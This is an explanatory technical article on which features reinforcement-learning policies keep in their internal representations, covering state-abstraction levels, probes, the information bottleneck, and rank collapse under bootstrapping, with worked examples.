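# Task-sufficient and general features in the representations of reinforcement-learning policies

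## Policies, representations and frozen probes: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, now usually a neural network, by giving it a numerical score after each action and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. During training, the network develops internal features, which are patterns of activation that vary with some properties of the input but not with others. Researchers who study these features ask which properties they capture when the training task is narrow. The task may require only a few distinctions, but the trained network may encode many more. It may also lose information in its input that another task would need.

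### Agents, rewards and values

Researchers call the learner an agent and the world it acts in the environment. At each step the agent gets an observation (such as a camera frame or game screen), picks an action, and gets a reward, which is a single number. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps observations to a choice of action. The state is the full condition of the environment at a given step, and an observation may reveal only part of it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could fit many locations, each requiring a different action. In such settings the agent needs some memory, so either its input includes the last few observations or it uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step.

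Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the shorter route gives a slightly higher return.

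A value function gives an agent's expected return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The optimal action-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, assumes that the agent acts optimally after that first action. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

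### Encoder and head

A policy network that works from images has two parts, an encoder and a head. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the encoder as a function $\phi$ that turns an observation $o_t$ into a vector $x_t = \phi(o_t)$. This vector of activations is the representation. The head computes an action or a value from $x_t$ alone.

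The well-known early network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) took as input the last four game screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. Two convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) and one further layer reduced these to 256 activations. The head was a single linear layer with one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions that a game allowed. Researchers can cut a network at any layer, so where the encoder ends is partly their choice. They commonly choose the last layer before the output.

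If two observations produce the same vector, the head must give the same output for both, but it can also give the same action for two quite different vectors. Most of what follows depends on this asymmetry.

### Three ways to learn from reward

A value-based method learns to predict returns and derives its policy from the predictions. The Atari network, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates $Q^*$. After action $a$ in state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and new state $s'$, the method computes a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which adds the reward to the network's discounted estimate of the best return from $s'$. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between this target and $Q(s,a)$. Over millions of steps, these updates pass information about late rewards back to earlier states. Mnih and colleagues suggested that a network trained this way from raw pixels may learn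 features directly relevant to distinguishing action-values. Two situations with the same best action can have very different action-values, so the training signal can push a DQN's encoder to separate them.

Policy-gradient methods skip the predictions and adjust the action probabilities directly. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent acts, observes the return $R_t$ that followed, and moves its weights $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)\, R_t$. Actions that preceded high returns become more probable. The gradient estimate is noisy because the return also depends on luck and on the agent's other actions. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return from that state, from $R_t$ reduces the noise without biasing the gradient.

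When the baseline is itself a learned value function, the result is an actor-critic method: the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future reward. The difference between how an action turned out and what the critic predicted is the advantage, and it replaces the raw return in the update. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, typically used one convolutional network with two heads, one for the policy and one for the value, and shared every layer below them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, is a widely used method of this type. Its main addition is a limit on how far each update pays off. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and $\hat{A}_t$ the estimated advantage. PPO maximises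 the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a better-than-expected action once that probability has risen by 20 percent. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. If the actor and critic share an encoder, the objective also includes the critic's squared error, so the encoder is trained for both. Sharing is optional, and Schulman and colleagues used separate networks when they compared objectives on simulated robots. Knowing that a policy was trained with PPO is therefore not enough to tell whether training the critic affected the policy's features.

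The methods also differ in the data they train on. On-policy data comes from the policy that training is currently improving. PPO, for example, runs its policy for a fixed number of steps, makes several passes over the results, then collects a fresh batch. Off-policy data can come from anywhere, including older versions of the agent or human demonstrations. DQN, which is off-policy, stores past experience (the one million most recent frames, in the Atari experiments) and trains on random samples from it. It also takes some of its actions at random to keep exploring. The source of the data matters for representations because an encoder gets no training signal from situations that don't appear in its data. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) notes that if the best action is to move left, on-policy samples will come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen.

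### Two objects, one action

Suppose a policy controls a gate on a recycling belt. It earns a reward for accepting drink cans and glass bottles and for rejecting everything else, and whether an accepted item is a can or a bottle has no effect on what happens later. Can versus bottle is an off-task variable, meaning a property of the situation that doesn't affect the optimal action. The policy may or may not represent the difference internally, and we can't find out by watching the gate, because it opens for both.

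A frozen probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict a variable from a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Researchers now also use them on robot policies. For example, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) describes linear probes that predict the 3D positions of a robot's wrist and of the object it is handling. A variable is decodable if a probe can predict it, but the policy may not use that variable. Belinkov (2021) reviews the known weaknesses of probing in *Probing Classifiers*.

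A representation is task-sufficient if it keeps every distinction needed to act optimally, which on the recycling belt is the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable objects. It is minimal if it keeps nothing else. In a minimal network, cans and bottles would produce the same activations, so a probe trained to separate them would be no more than 50% accurate on an even mix. A general representation also keeps distinctions that this task does not need but others might. Probes on a fully general network could recover whether an object is a can or a bottle, its colour, its orientation and perhaps the lighting in the room. Such a network is also task-sufficient, and its gate could open and close at exactly the same moments as the minimal network's.

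Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$, in bits. If cans and bottles are equally common among the accepted objects, learning which one is on the belt provides one bit of information. A representation that always reveals the object type has one bit of mutual information with it, and a representation that is identical for both types has zero. Processing cannot add information about the world, so an encoder's output never contains more of it than the input did.

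A representation can contain information, in this sense, that a linear probe cannot read. Alain and Bengio fitted probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A probe on the raw input got 99 percent of validation images wrong, and one near the end of the network got 31 percent wrong. The pixels held at least as much information as any later layer, but the network had put that information in a form that a linear predictor could use.

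### A small test

Nissani (2020), in *Unsupervisedly Learned Representations*, ran nearly the same experiment as the recycling-belt one, using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An agent with a single 300-unit hidden layer earned rewards for picking odd digits and skipping even ones, and learned to do so about 99 percent of the time. Nissani then froze that layer and trained a linear classifier on it to identify the digit, from 0 to 9. The classifier was right about 72 percent of the time.

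Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes about 3.3 bits, and the task needed only one bit. A representation that held parity alone would leave five candidates and allow about 20 percent accuracy, so at 72 percent this network was clearly not minimal. Nissani nonetheless called the result poor, and comparisons with other networks support that view. A similar network rewarded for naming the digits themselves got about 98 percent of test images right. In a different MNIST network, Alain and Bengio found that linear probes misclassified about 8 percent of digits at the start of the network and only 2 percent after some layers of untrained, random weights. These figures suggest that training on odd versus even made the individual digits harder to read than they had been in the image. Nissani gives no figure for an untrained copy of the same network, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

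A narrow training signal does not by itself determine which features a network keeps. Evidence from supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples, is mixed. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five and trained a network on only the coarse labels. The last layer still separated the original ten classes so well that a linear classifier on top of it performed comparably to networks trained on all ten. In contrast, a theoretical analysis in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) found that training on coarse labels strengthens features common to a whole class but leaves features specific to one subclass nearly undetectable, because they appear in fewer training examples.

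### Why it matters what a policy represents

Distinctions that a task doesn't require matter partly because they can harm an agent's performance outside its training conditions. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares an agent whose input keeps task-irrelevant colours with one whose input hides them. Regret is the reward an agent misses relative to a reference policy. In training, the two agents' regrets were nearly equal, at 0.002 and 0.000. In the generalisation test, the agent that kept the colours had a regret of 0.911, while the other's remained zero.

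Missing distinctions become a problem when someone wants to reuse the network. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't need the colour of buildings to navigate. An encoder that discards colour works well until the passenger asks to stop at the red house. A new head cannot help because it never receives the colour information, so the encoder itself needs more training. Nissani's network is a milder case, since a digit reader built on its odd-or-even features would at first be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

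Solving a maze does not show that an agent has something like a map of it, because networks that perform well can represent the same task differently. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks on the same maze, one with DQN and one with PPO. The networks were identical except for their heads, and both learned to solve the maze. The agents' routes alone would not have shown which network was which, but their internal representations differed. The DQN network had similar activations for places that occupy equivalent positions in the maze's layout, while the PPO network had similar activations for places where the best move is the same.

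## How much information a task requires

For its head to output the best action, an encoder must at least group places by their best move, as the PPO network did in the maze. Researchers have defined several stricter requirements for agents that may also have to learn values, predict what happens next or cope with new rewards. On a task small enough to write out in full, each requirement can be expressed as a specific number of bits.

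### A task small enough to count

Suppose an agent works at a fruit stall for two days. Each day it sees one piece of fruit on a coloured tray and either eats the fruit or passes. Eating fruit A earns a reward of 1, eating B earns 3, and eating C or D, which are poisonous, earns −1. Passing earns 0. The tray is one of five colours, and its colour is the same on both days.

The fruit on day one affects which fruit arrives on day two, whether or not the agent eats the first one. After A, B or C, the fruit on day two is A or B with equal probability. After D, it is B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. There is no discounting.

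An agent that acts well expects a reward of 2 on day two in either case. After A, B or C, it gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2 on average. After D, it eats B and passes on C, for an average of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2. Adding this 2 to the immediate reward gives the optimal action-values for day one: 3 for eating A, 5 for eating B, 1 for eating C or D, and 2 for passing on anything.

If all 20 pairs of fruit and colour are equally likely, a representation that keeps both holds $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits. Most of this information is unnecessary for the task, but the exact amount depends on how "necessary" is defined.

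### Levels of state abstraction

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that sorts the states into groups, so that the agent sees only the group. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five types, each with its own condition for grouping two states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) restates these conditions formally. The first five rows below apply them to day one at the stall, and the last row adds a stricter condition from later work.

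| Two states may share a group if they have the same… | Groups on day one | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal action | AB, CD | 2 | 1 |
| optimal action and optimal value | A, B, CD | 3 | 1.5 |
| $Q^*$ for every action | A, B, CD | 3 | 1.5 |
| action-values under every policy | A, B, C, D | 4 | 2 |
| rewards, and chances of reaching each group next (bisimulation) | A, B, C, D | 4 | 2 |
| rewards, and chances of each next observation | every fruit–colour pair | 20 | 4.32 |

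The conditions get stricter down the table, and any grouping that satisfies one also satisfies those above it. Tray colour is an off-task variable, and the agent can ignore it under all five of the original conditions.

The number of bits the task requires depends on how often each group comes up. With three groups, the agent sees the CD group half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. Specifying CD takes 1 bit and specifying A or B takes 2, so the average is 1.5 bits. If poisonous fruit were rare, the average would fall even though the number of groups stayed the same.

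Bisimulation has the most involved definition. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in G} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} T(s' \mid s_2,a),$$

where $R$ is the expected reward and $T$ the transition probability. The groups appear in their own definition, so one finds them by repeated splitting. Start by grouping states that pay the same for every action, which puts C and D together. Then check where each leads. C leads to fruit B half the time and D leads to it two thirds of the time, so they have to separate. Colour never forces a split, because a red tray and a blue tray with the same fruit lead to the same groups with the same probabilities.

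C and D have identical optimal action-values and different futures. The difference matters to an agent that doesn't act optimally. One that ate everything would expect 2 on day two after C but only 5/3 after D, which is why the "every policy" row also separates them. (Strictly, that row covers policies that treat the members of a group alike. A policy that chose by tray colour would give the colours different values.)

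Real networks rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly. For groups whose members differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in $Q^*$, Abel bounds the lost return by $2\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is $20R_{\max}$, a fifth of the maximum possible return. This is a worst case, but it shows that small errors in a grouping can add up over a long task.

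### Enough to act on, too little to learn from

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines tests of a representation for two of these levels. A representation is $\pi^*$-sufficient if any two states that it maps to the same output have the same optimal policy. It is $Q^*$-sufficient if any two such states have the same optimal value for every action. $Q^*$-sufficiency implies $\pi^*$-sufficiency, since the best action is the one with the highest value, but the reverse doesn't hold.

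The task-sufficient representation defined earlier is $\pi^*$-sufficient, so it can express the best policy. But an agent also has to find that policy, and some learning methods can't do so using only the distinctions this representation makes.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example with four states. The agent chooses twice between a solid and a dashed action. At the start, solid gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich state, while dashed gives 1 and leads to a poor state. In the rich state, both actions give 3. In the poor state, dashed gives 1 and solid gives 0. Choosing solid and then dashed gives the highest possible total, 3, while starting with dashed gives at most 2.

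Dashed is an optimal action in both the rich and the poor state, so a representation can merge them and still express the best plan. But Q-learning, the method behind DQN, then has a single estimate, $v$, of the merged state's value. It values solid at $0 + v$ and dashed at $1 + v$, so it ranks dashed higher whatever $v$ is. More data doesn't help, because the difference between the rich and poor states was the only reason to choose solid, and the representation no longer includes it.

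*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises how Q-learning behaves when states are grouped. If the groups preserve $Q^*$ or anything finer, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. If they preserve only the optimal action and its value, Q-learning may never converge, though its highest-valued actions are still optimal. If they preserve only the optimal action, Q-learning can converge to a bad policy.

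In a gridworld from the same paper, stricter conditions require keeping more of the state. Each state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter, and the penalty for one action depends on the colour. Preserving $Q^*$ requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates. Preserving just the best action requires a single coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone produces a suboptimal policy.

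All this concerns methods that learn values. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work when a state abstraction preserves only the optimal action. In Jong and Stone's example, REINFORCE would compare whole returns, 3 against at most 2, without estimating the merged state's value. An actor-critic method could fail as Q-learning does if it scored each action by its reward plus the critic's estimate for the merged state. How much information a task requires therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

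*A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability* (Bleile, 2025) considers agents that never see part of the state. The missing part is "relatively ignorable" if leaving it out doesn't change the expected value of the estimate that the agent needs. For instance, a genetic marker could be ignorable if it affects how a disease progresses but not which treatment works better. In a two-by-two gridworld with a hidden mode, Q-learning earned an average return of 9.79 when the mode didn't affect movement and 7.06 when one mode reversed every action.

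Bleile also explains the condition more loosely, saying that the best action is the same whatever value the missing variable takes. This looser condition doesn't guarantee that Q-learning succeeds. In Jong and Stone's example, the variable that separates rich from poor meets it, but Q-learning fails without that variable. The gridworld experiment doesn't show that the looser condition is enough, because the hidden mode in the successful run changed neither rewards nor transitions and so could have been dropped even under bisimulation.

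### More information can still be the wrong information

The last row of the fruit table comes from *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024), which extends the hierarchy to agents with memory. In the paper, an observation-predictive representation can predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation. A self-predictive representation can predict the expected reward and the representation at the next step, which is the bisimulation condition. The paper shows that every observation-predictive representation is self-predictive and that every self-predictive one preserves $Q^*$, but the reverse implications can fail. At the stall, predicting the next observation means predicting tomorrow's tray colour, so the agent has to keep today's colour in its representation.

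Reward prediction is a separate condition here, and dropping it changes the result. Suppose a representation has to predict only tomorrow's observation. A, B and C all give the same forecast, while D gives a different one. Combined with five colours, this makes 10 groups, and they hold

$$\log_2 5 + 0.81 = 3.13 \text{ bits},$$

where 0.81 bits is the information in whether the fruit is D. That is over three times what the best action requires, but the representation has merged two edible fruits with a poisonous one. The agent's best option is to eat A, B and C alike, for an average day-one reward of 0.75. With the one-bit grouping into edible and poisonous, it would earn 1.

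The number of bits in a representation isn't enough to tell whether it is sufficient for a task. Similarly, even if a probe can read many variables from a network, the network may still lack the one that a later task needs.

Rakelly and colleagues showed that one form of forward prediction suffices for any reward. In their setting, the reward depends only on the state, so predicting future states also captures future rewards. The stall does not contradict this result, because there the next day's observation contains no information about the reward for eating C.

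A representation that only has to predict its own next value needs even less information. It can give the same output for every input, which makes the prediction perfect but carries zero bits. Ni and colleagues prove that also requiring the representation to predict $Q^*$ rules this out, because the two conditions together determine the reward. At the stall, eating A is worth 3 in total and the next day is worth 2, so the reward for eating A must be 1.

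### Symmetry, and the difference between value and action

The levels so far compare each action with the action of the same name, so they miss symmetries. For example, in a two-by-two grid with the goal in the north-east corner, the agent should go east from the north-west square and north from the south-east square. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps these two squares, swaps north with east and south with west, and leaves the task unchanged, but none of the five levels can merge the two squares.

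Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, uses MDP homomorphisms to exploit such symmetries. A homomorphism maps one MDP to another, often smaller one. It has a function $f$ that maps states to states and, for each state $s$, a function $g_s$ that maps its actions to actions, such that

$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad T'(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s'':\, f(s'') = f(s')} T(s'' \mid s,a).$$

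In words, matching actions earn the same reward and lead to matching states with the same probabilities. If every $g_s$ leaves the actions unchanged, this is bisimulation. In the grid, $f$ merges the two squares and $g_s$ matches "east" from one with "north" from the other.

An agent can solve the smaller problem and then apply the solution to the full one by translating "go to the goal" into a move east or north. The merged state is enough to compute the distance to the goal, but a head that received only this state could not choose between the two moves.

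*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in agents that pursue many different goals. In its simplest example, an agent on a number line moves left or right towards a goal. The optimal value $V^*$, a single number for each state and goal, depends only on the distance to the goal, so a representation of the distance predicts it perfectly. But goals one step to the left and one step to the right then have the same representation, even though they need opposite actions. A representation that preserved $Q^*$ would have to distinguish left from right.

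They define the action gap of a goal representation $Z$ as

$$\Delta_A = I(A; G \mid S, Z),$$

the information that the goal $G$ still provides about the optimal action $A$ once one knows the state $S$ and the representation. If the gap is zero, $Z$ is action-sufficient. In the number-line example, with the two goals equally likely, a representation of distance has a gap of one bit.

Hyeon and colleagues then computed these quantities exactly for many representations in a 4-by-4 grid where an agent moves coloured cubes. Success at the task followed the action gap much more closely than the value gap. The agent tended to succeed with a representation that kept only the direction of the goal and not its distance. A representation that kept only $V^*$ did not distinguish between goals that needed different actions.

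The experiments also included simulated robots on OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. In each controller, a high-level policy picks a subgoal and passes a compressed version of it to a low-level policy, which acts. When the compressed version was learned by training on actions instead of values, success rose from 16 to 41 percent on one task with three cubes and from 1 to 28 percent on a similar task with four.

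Passing on the subgoal uncompressed loses no information, so it is action-sufficient by definition. But this approach succeeded only 23 percent of the time on the three-cube task, probably because the high-level policy had to predict many irrelevant details. Sufficiency alone therefore doesn't make a representation useful, and designers often want compression as well.

### Sufficiency plus compression

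The information bottleneck combines the two aims in one objective. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the thing worth knowing and $Z$ the representation. The method looks for an encoder that minimises

$$\beta\, I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y).$$

The first term penalizes each bit of information that $Z$ keeps about the input, and the second rewards each bit that $Z$ provides about $Y$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

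In the stall example, let $Y$ be the best action on day one. Lower scores are better. Keeping the whole observation scores $4.32\beta - 1$, keeping only edible versus poisonous scores $\beta - 1$, and keeping nothing scores 0. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the best representation is the minimal sufficient one, which keeps only edible versus poisonous. When $\beta$ is above 1, keeping nothing scores best, and the agent can no longer tell which items are edible.

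One weakness of bits is that they measure how much a distinction reduces uncertainty, which can have little to do with its effect on reward. A hazard that appears once in a thousand steps contributes about 0.01 bits, even if missing it is fatal, so a strong bottleneck could discard information about the hazard with almost no effect on the objective. Abel avoids this problem by weighing compression against the value of the resulting policy.

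In *Observations Meet Actions*, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply the bottleneck to agents that face a hidden context $C$, such as a robot carrying an unknown load. The agent compresses the first few steps of an episode, $O$, into a code $Z$. The code is observation-sufficient if it keeps all the information those steps held about the context, so that $I(C;O) = I(C;Z)$. It is weakly control-sufficient if some policy that uses it gets as much reward as one that knows the context. It is strongly control-sufficient if the optimal action-values given the code match those given the true context in each case, not just on average.

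An observation-sufficient code can still lead an agent to choose poorly, because the observation itself may lack information the task requires. In one example, the agent wins 1 for choosing the action that matches a hidden context and loses 1 otherwise. If its observation indicates the right context 80 percent of the time, an agent using a code that keeps everything in the observation can earn 0.6 on average, while an agent that knew the context would earn 1.

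A strongly control-sufficient code need not be observation-sufficient, although Gu and colleagues state that it always is. They assume in their proof that if two contexts have different transitions, their optimal action-values must differ somewhere. Fruits C and D are a counterexample. If the hidden context is which of the two was on the tray, a code that ignores the difference preserves every optimal action-value but loses information that day two's fruit would reveal. Good control can therefore require less information than identifying the context, which is consistent with the rest of the hierarchy.

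### More rewards, finer groups

All the counts above are for a single reward function. Rakelly and colleagues define both kinds of sufficiency relative to a set of reward functions, $\mathcal{R}$. Two states may share an output only if they have the same optimal policy, or the same $Q^*$, under every reward function in the set. Adding a reward function can therefore split a group of states that share an output, but it cannot merge two groups.

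Suppose the stall's owner finds a way to cook D, and eating it now gives a reward of 2. An agent that has to be ready for either the old or the new reward function must distinguish three groups: A and B together, C, and D. That takes 1.5 bits instead of 1. Suppose the agent must also be ready for a third reward function, which gives 1 for eating from a red tray and −1 for eating from any other. Tray colour, previously an off-task variable, now matters to the task, so each group splits into red and not red. The agent then needs 2.22 bits to distinguish six groups.

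With two actions, each extra reward function can at most double the number of groups, so choosing the best action can require distinguishing all 20 fruit–colour pairs only if there are at least five reward functions. Preserving $Q^*$ can require distinguishing all 20 with just one reward function, if every pair gives a different reward. A general representation can therefore be necessary because there are many tasks or, at least for an agent that learns values, because a single task has finely graded rewards.

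In practice, an agent trains on some tasks and meets others later. Walsh and colleagues propose solving several source tasks, finding which features each one needs, and cautiously keeping any feature that at least one of them needs. They note that this rule can fail if there are few source tasks or the new task is unusual. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* defines abstractions whose guarantees hold with respect to a distribution of tasks, which makes the guarantees' dependence on the choice of tasks explicit.

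The level of the hierarchy also affects what transfers to a new task. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares groups of states that preserve $Q^*$ with groups that preserve predictions of future rewards. The $Q^*$ groups "overfit" to one task and can prevent an agent from finding the best policy in the next. The reward-predictive groups still work when rewards and transitions change, provided that the states in each group remain equivalent. At the stall, an agent that had merged C with D because their $Q^*$ values were equal could not learn to treat them differently once D became worth eating. An agent that had kept all four fruits apart could adapt, but not if the new reward depended on the colour of the tray.

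## What reward training writes into a network

These conditions describe a network's representation after training. Training produces that representation through many small weight changes, each of which follows the slope of a loss, the quantity being minimised. Calculating those slopes for the fruit stall shows which distinctions a reward signal creates and which it leaves in place.

### The push from each loss

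Suppose that the policy at the stall computes one number for each observation, called a logit and written $z$, and eats with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and raising the logit makes eating more likely. The expected return and its slope are

$$J = p\,Q(\text{eat}) + (1-p)\,Q(\text{pass}), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\big[Q(\text{eat}) - Q(\text{pass})\big].$$

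REINFORCE follows this slope on average, with or without a baseline. For fruit A on day one, the bracket is 3 − 2 = 1, so the slope with respect to the logit is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$.

A value network instead has an output that predicts the return from eating. If its loss is half the squared error, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that output is the target minus the prediction.

| Fruit | $Q$(eat) − $Q$(pass) | Push on the policy's logit at $p = 0.5$ | Push on a predicted value of 2 | Push on a predicted value of 4 |
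|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −3 |
| D | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −3 |

If the value network starts by predicting 2 for everything, both losses push up for A and B, three times as hard for B, and down equally for C and D. Once the predicted value for A and B has risen to 4, the value loss pushes A down and B up. A network with identical features for A and B could do no better than predict 4 for both, and the opposite pushes would continue until the features separated. The policy loss, however, keeps pushing both fruits up until $p$ is close to 1, where $p(1-p)$ approaches zero. A policy network can use the same features for A and B without losing any reward, so training does not reward it for separating them.

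The unequal speeds can still affect the trained network. If training can adjust each fruit's logit separately, B's probability reaches about 0.97 by the time A's reaches 0.9, and the gap between their logits settles near $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A probe might then find a difference between A and B even though the policy never needed to distinguish them.

C and D have the same optimal action-values, so a fully trained value network need not separate them, but it might do so during training. Value-based methods usually bootstrap, meaning that their targets include the network's own estimates of later returns, so the targets for C and D can differ until the estimates for day two are accurate. Lyle and Rowland (2021) point out in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* that a bootstrapping agent has to express a sequence of value functions on its way to the final one.

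### Features that reward leaves alone

Both losses reach the encoder through the head. Let $x$ be the features for one observation and $w_a$ the head's weight vector for action $a$, so that the output for that action is $w_a \cdot x$. If the loss pushes this output by an amount $g_a$, the push on the features is

$$\sum_a g_a\, w_a.$$

This sum lies in the span of the head's weight vectors, the set of directions reachable by combining them. For a single value output, Lyle and Rowland show that each state's features move by the prediction error times the head's weight vector.

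A two-action policy depends only on the difference $w_{\text{eat}} - w_{\text{pass}}$. The gradient from the head therefore moves the features of every fruit along a single line, A and B in one direction and C and D in the other. The 2013 Atari network had 256 features and at most 18 actions, so at any point in training the gradient from its head had no component in at least 238 independent directions. A critic that shares the encoder adds only one more weight vector, though its loss does separate A from B.

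Features can still change in directions that have no effect on the output, because training also adjusts the earlier layers. When the activations in those layers change, the final layer of the encoder can carry the change into any direction. These side effects of improving the output may strengthen or weaken an unneeded distinction.

A distinction present in the randomly initialised network can therefore survive training without any reward for keeping it. Suppose that one feature at the stall varies with tray colour and the head gives it a weight of zero. The gradient with respect to that feature is then zero for every fruit. Random layers often contain such features, and in Alain and Bengio's experiment a probe classified digits more accurately from random layers than from raw pixels. When a probe can read an off-task variable from a trained policy, training may have played no part in making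 it readable.

Bootstrapping can also add information about which states follow which. Lyle and Rowland first analyse an agent that stores one value per state in a table. If its targets are Monte Carlo returns, the complete returns it has observed, the values move in a straight line from their starting point to the correct values. If its targets are bootstrapped, each state's value moves towards the values of the states that follow it, so the values reflect the environment's transitions during learning, even if the environment never gives a reward.

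This result does not directly apply to a network that learns its features and head together. If rewards are rare, the head can reach the correct prediction of almost zero by shrinking its own weights. The gradient reaching the features is proportional to those weights, so it shrinks too, and the features stay close to where they were.

### How features disappear

A narrow layer leaves less room for unneeded features. If the stall's encoder had only two features, the weight vectors of a value head with two outputs could span the whole feature space, and the head's gradient could then move the features in any direction.

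Weight decay, which is common in training, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Gradients offset this shrinkage for weights that help earn reward, but the other weights fade. If decay removes one part in 100,000 per step, a weight with no gradient falls to about 0.005 percent of its original size after a million steps. A probe can scale a faint feature back up, so decay makes the feature undetectable only once it is smaller than the noise or rounding error.

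Value-based training can also remove features with no such addition. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected a network's features for many observations into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how far the features extend along each of a set of independent directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for 99 percent of the total:

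$$\text{srank}_{0.01} = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\Big\},$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values and $d$ is the number of features. Singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, for example, give an effective rank of 3.

In DQN agents that learned Atari games from a fixed set of recorded play, the effective rank rose or held steady before falling, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Four times as much data did not prevent the fall. More gradient steps per batch of new experience made it worse, and scores generally dropped along with the rank. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a linear head on the network's features could still express $Q^*$ in a small gridworld where they could compute it exactly. The linear head's error grew as the rank fell, so these networks were losing distinctions that the task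 required.

Several control experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the collapse. The rank still collapsed when the researchers restarted the network from random weights at every round of fitting, and when they evaluated one fixed policy instead of improving it. It did not collapse when the network learned from Monte Carlo returns or from the correct $Q^*$ values. In their theoretical account, each round of fitting slightly smooths the targets, and the smoothed output supplies the targets for the next round, so fine distinctions fade further each time.

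Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well a partly trained network can learn something new. They took saved copies of Atari agents, trained each copy to reproduce the outputs of a random network, and measured the remaining error. Copies saved later in training did modestly worse in most of the games tested, which they call capacity loss. In a simpler experiment, networks learned 30 successive sets of random targets for the same 1,000 MNIST digits. Small networks got worse with each new set, while those with around a million weights got better.

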